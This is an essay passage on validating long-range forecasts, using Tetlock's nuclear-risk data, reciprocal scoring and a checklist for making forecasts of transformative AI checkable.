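Readers in 2026 can't wait until 2050 to learn who forecasts 2050 well. They could use short-term records to judge forecasters if people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over decades. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked specialists which questions about AI forecasting most needed research. The specialists gave the highest importance rating, 4.62 out of 5, to the question of how best to validate forecasts, using historical data or near-term progress, though only eight people rated it. The resulting research agenda leaves open whether near-term progress can validate a longer forecast. It suggests following the same forecasters for years to see whether those who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones.

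Such a study would need many forecasters. With only 34, as in Tetlock's 1997 group, the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a real but weaker correlation could go undetected.

Tetlock and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. The nuclear experts outperformed the non-experts after five years and after 25. But anything that happens in the first five years also counts towards the 25-year result. Pakistan's 1998 tests, for example, improved the scores of everyone who had given Pakistan a high probability in 1997, at all three horizons. Some of the link between early and late accuracy therefore comes from this overlap. A better test would score the later years separately, using only countries that didn't have the bomb when those years began.

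The researchers also extended their results to 50 and 100 years by fitting a curve in which the error after t years is

1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where α and β are chosen to fit the data. The error starts at zero and rises towards 1. Fitting the curve to just the nuclear experts' rounded scores at 5 and 25 years gives an error of about 0.07 after 50 years and 0.11 after 100. The researchers' own projection likewise has these experts comfortably beating "always 50%" after a century. But so did "always 0%" after 25 years, so that is a low bar. The curve also comes from only three horizons, and nothing in the data shows that errors keep growing in the same way for another 75 years.

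Even a reliable link between short-range and long-range accuracy might not help much. In 1997, Tetlock also asked about the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better on the first two questions because no such attack happened. But trusting them for that reason gives almost the same answer about the coming decades as trusting the non-experts. The experts would also have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war before 2007.

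In other cases, two forecasters disagree about the distant future but agree about the near future. Suppose one thinks computing power will keep growing at today's rate until 2050, and the other thinks it will stop growing in 2035. They will make the same predictions for 2030 and get the same score.

This is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe. *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in which experts and superforecasters forecast dangers to humanity. Suppose one participant gave human extinction a 10% chance by 2100 and another gave it 1%, with the risk spread evenly over the 78 years. The first forecast implies a 0.4% chance of extinction in the first three years, and the second implies a 0.04% chance. Humanity's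 survival until 2025 therefore favours the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.004.

Near-term questions on other subjects give more information. For example, the institute's 2025 review found that the experts had predicted more accurately than the superforecasters when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI improves at mathematics. It would support their view of extinction only as far as the danger depends on the speed of AI progress, and people who disagree about the danger often disagree about how much it depends on speed.

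A reader can check immediately whether a forecaster's long-range answers are consistent with each other. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years should say 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, unless they expect the risk to change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the more accurate nuclear experts were also more consistent in this way, but in their regression the difference between experts and non-experts wasn't statistically significant. This check can reveal a problem with a set of forecasts, but forecasts that pass it can still all be wrong.

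### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards people for careful forecasts when the outcome is decades away or may never be known. The organisers ask each person to predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and can pay them within weeks according to how close they get. If you believe the other group will study the evidence carefully and get close to the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth, so you have a financial reason to do the research.

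This gives forecasters an incentive to make an effort, which Muehlhauser found missing from most long-range exercises. But it rewards agreement, and people can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose you have studied the evidence and think human-level AI is 12 years away, but you expect the other group's median to be 30 years. If the penalty is the square of the difference, you expect to lose 18² = 324 points by saying 12 and none by saying 30. If everybody reasons like this, everybody says 30 and gets a perfect score. Forecasts would then follow Platt's law because people expected one another to follow it, and they would settle on any other number for the same reason if people expected one another to choose it.

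Agreement has some value when forecasters have worked separately. In the nuclear and border forecasts, averaging several people's answers improved accuracy, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging cancels random errors, but it can't remove a bias that everyone shares. People who try to predict one another's answers also have a reason to leave out information that only they have.

Shared outlooks may also influence forecasts more as the horizon lengthens. In Tetlock's 1997 group, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of nuclear war. The magnitude of the correlation was 0.55 for ten-year forecasts and 0.77 for hundred-year forecasts. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* criticizes the long-range answers in one forecasting tournament because they "read more like opinion polls". The nuclear figures fit that description fairly well. An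 opinion can still be correct, but people who share an outlook will agree whether or not their opinion is correct.

Researchers could test reciprocal scoring on questions that resolve within a year by comparing its forecasts with those of people rewarded for accuracy. A good result would show that the method gets people to forecast carefully over a year. Using that result to support forecasts for 2050 would still require some reason to think that short-range accuracy carries over to longer ranges.

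### What a forecast must state to be checkable

Someone who makes a long-range forecast today can at least make sure that people will be able to judge it later. The examples in this table are for a hypothetical forecast of transformative AI made in 2020:

| The forecast should state | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event that strangers would judge the same way | Vague wording | "World output grows by more than 15% in a calendar year" |
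| Where the outcome data will come from, with a substitute | Missing data | "World Bank figures, or the IMF's if those stop" |
| Probabilities for several dates | No stated confidence | "10% by 2035, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2080" |
| What a simple rule would forecast | No baseline | "Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives 32% by 2050" |
| Who will score it, when and how | Weak incentives | "An outside group will publish Brier scores in 2036, 2051 and 2081" |
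| The method, and how forecasters came to use it | Poor study design | "We chose half the forecasters at random to use a computing-power model" |
| The forecasters' training and the information they had | Doubtful comparability | "Two hours of calibration training; data up to June 2020" |
| Its conditions, and a forecast for when they fail | Open systems | "If governments limit training runs before 2035, 25% by 2050" |

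Laplace's rule is a weak baseline for AI, for the reasons Davidson gave, but it is more useful to choose a weak baseline in 2020 than a clever one in 2050, after seeing the result. The condition about governments can't cover everything that might interfere, as Oreskes and colleagues would point out, but it does settle in advance whether a ban on large training runs excuses the forecast.

A precise definition can also miss the event that forecasters had in mind. AI might transform medicine, warfare and government without ever making world output grow by 15% in a year, and a forecast defined by that growth rate would then be counted as wrong. Forecasters can reduce this risk by naming several measures, or by appointing judges in advance to decide whether the intended event has happened. Cotra published her inputs and gave probabilities for different years, so her forecast already meets some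 of the requirements for validation. The event it predicts is the hardest part to check, because people in 2050 could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it had been as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.
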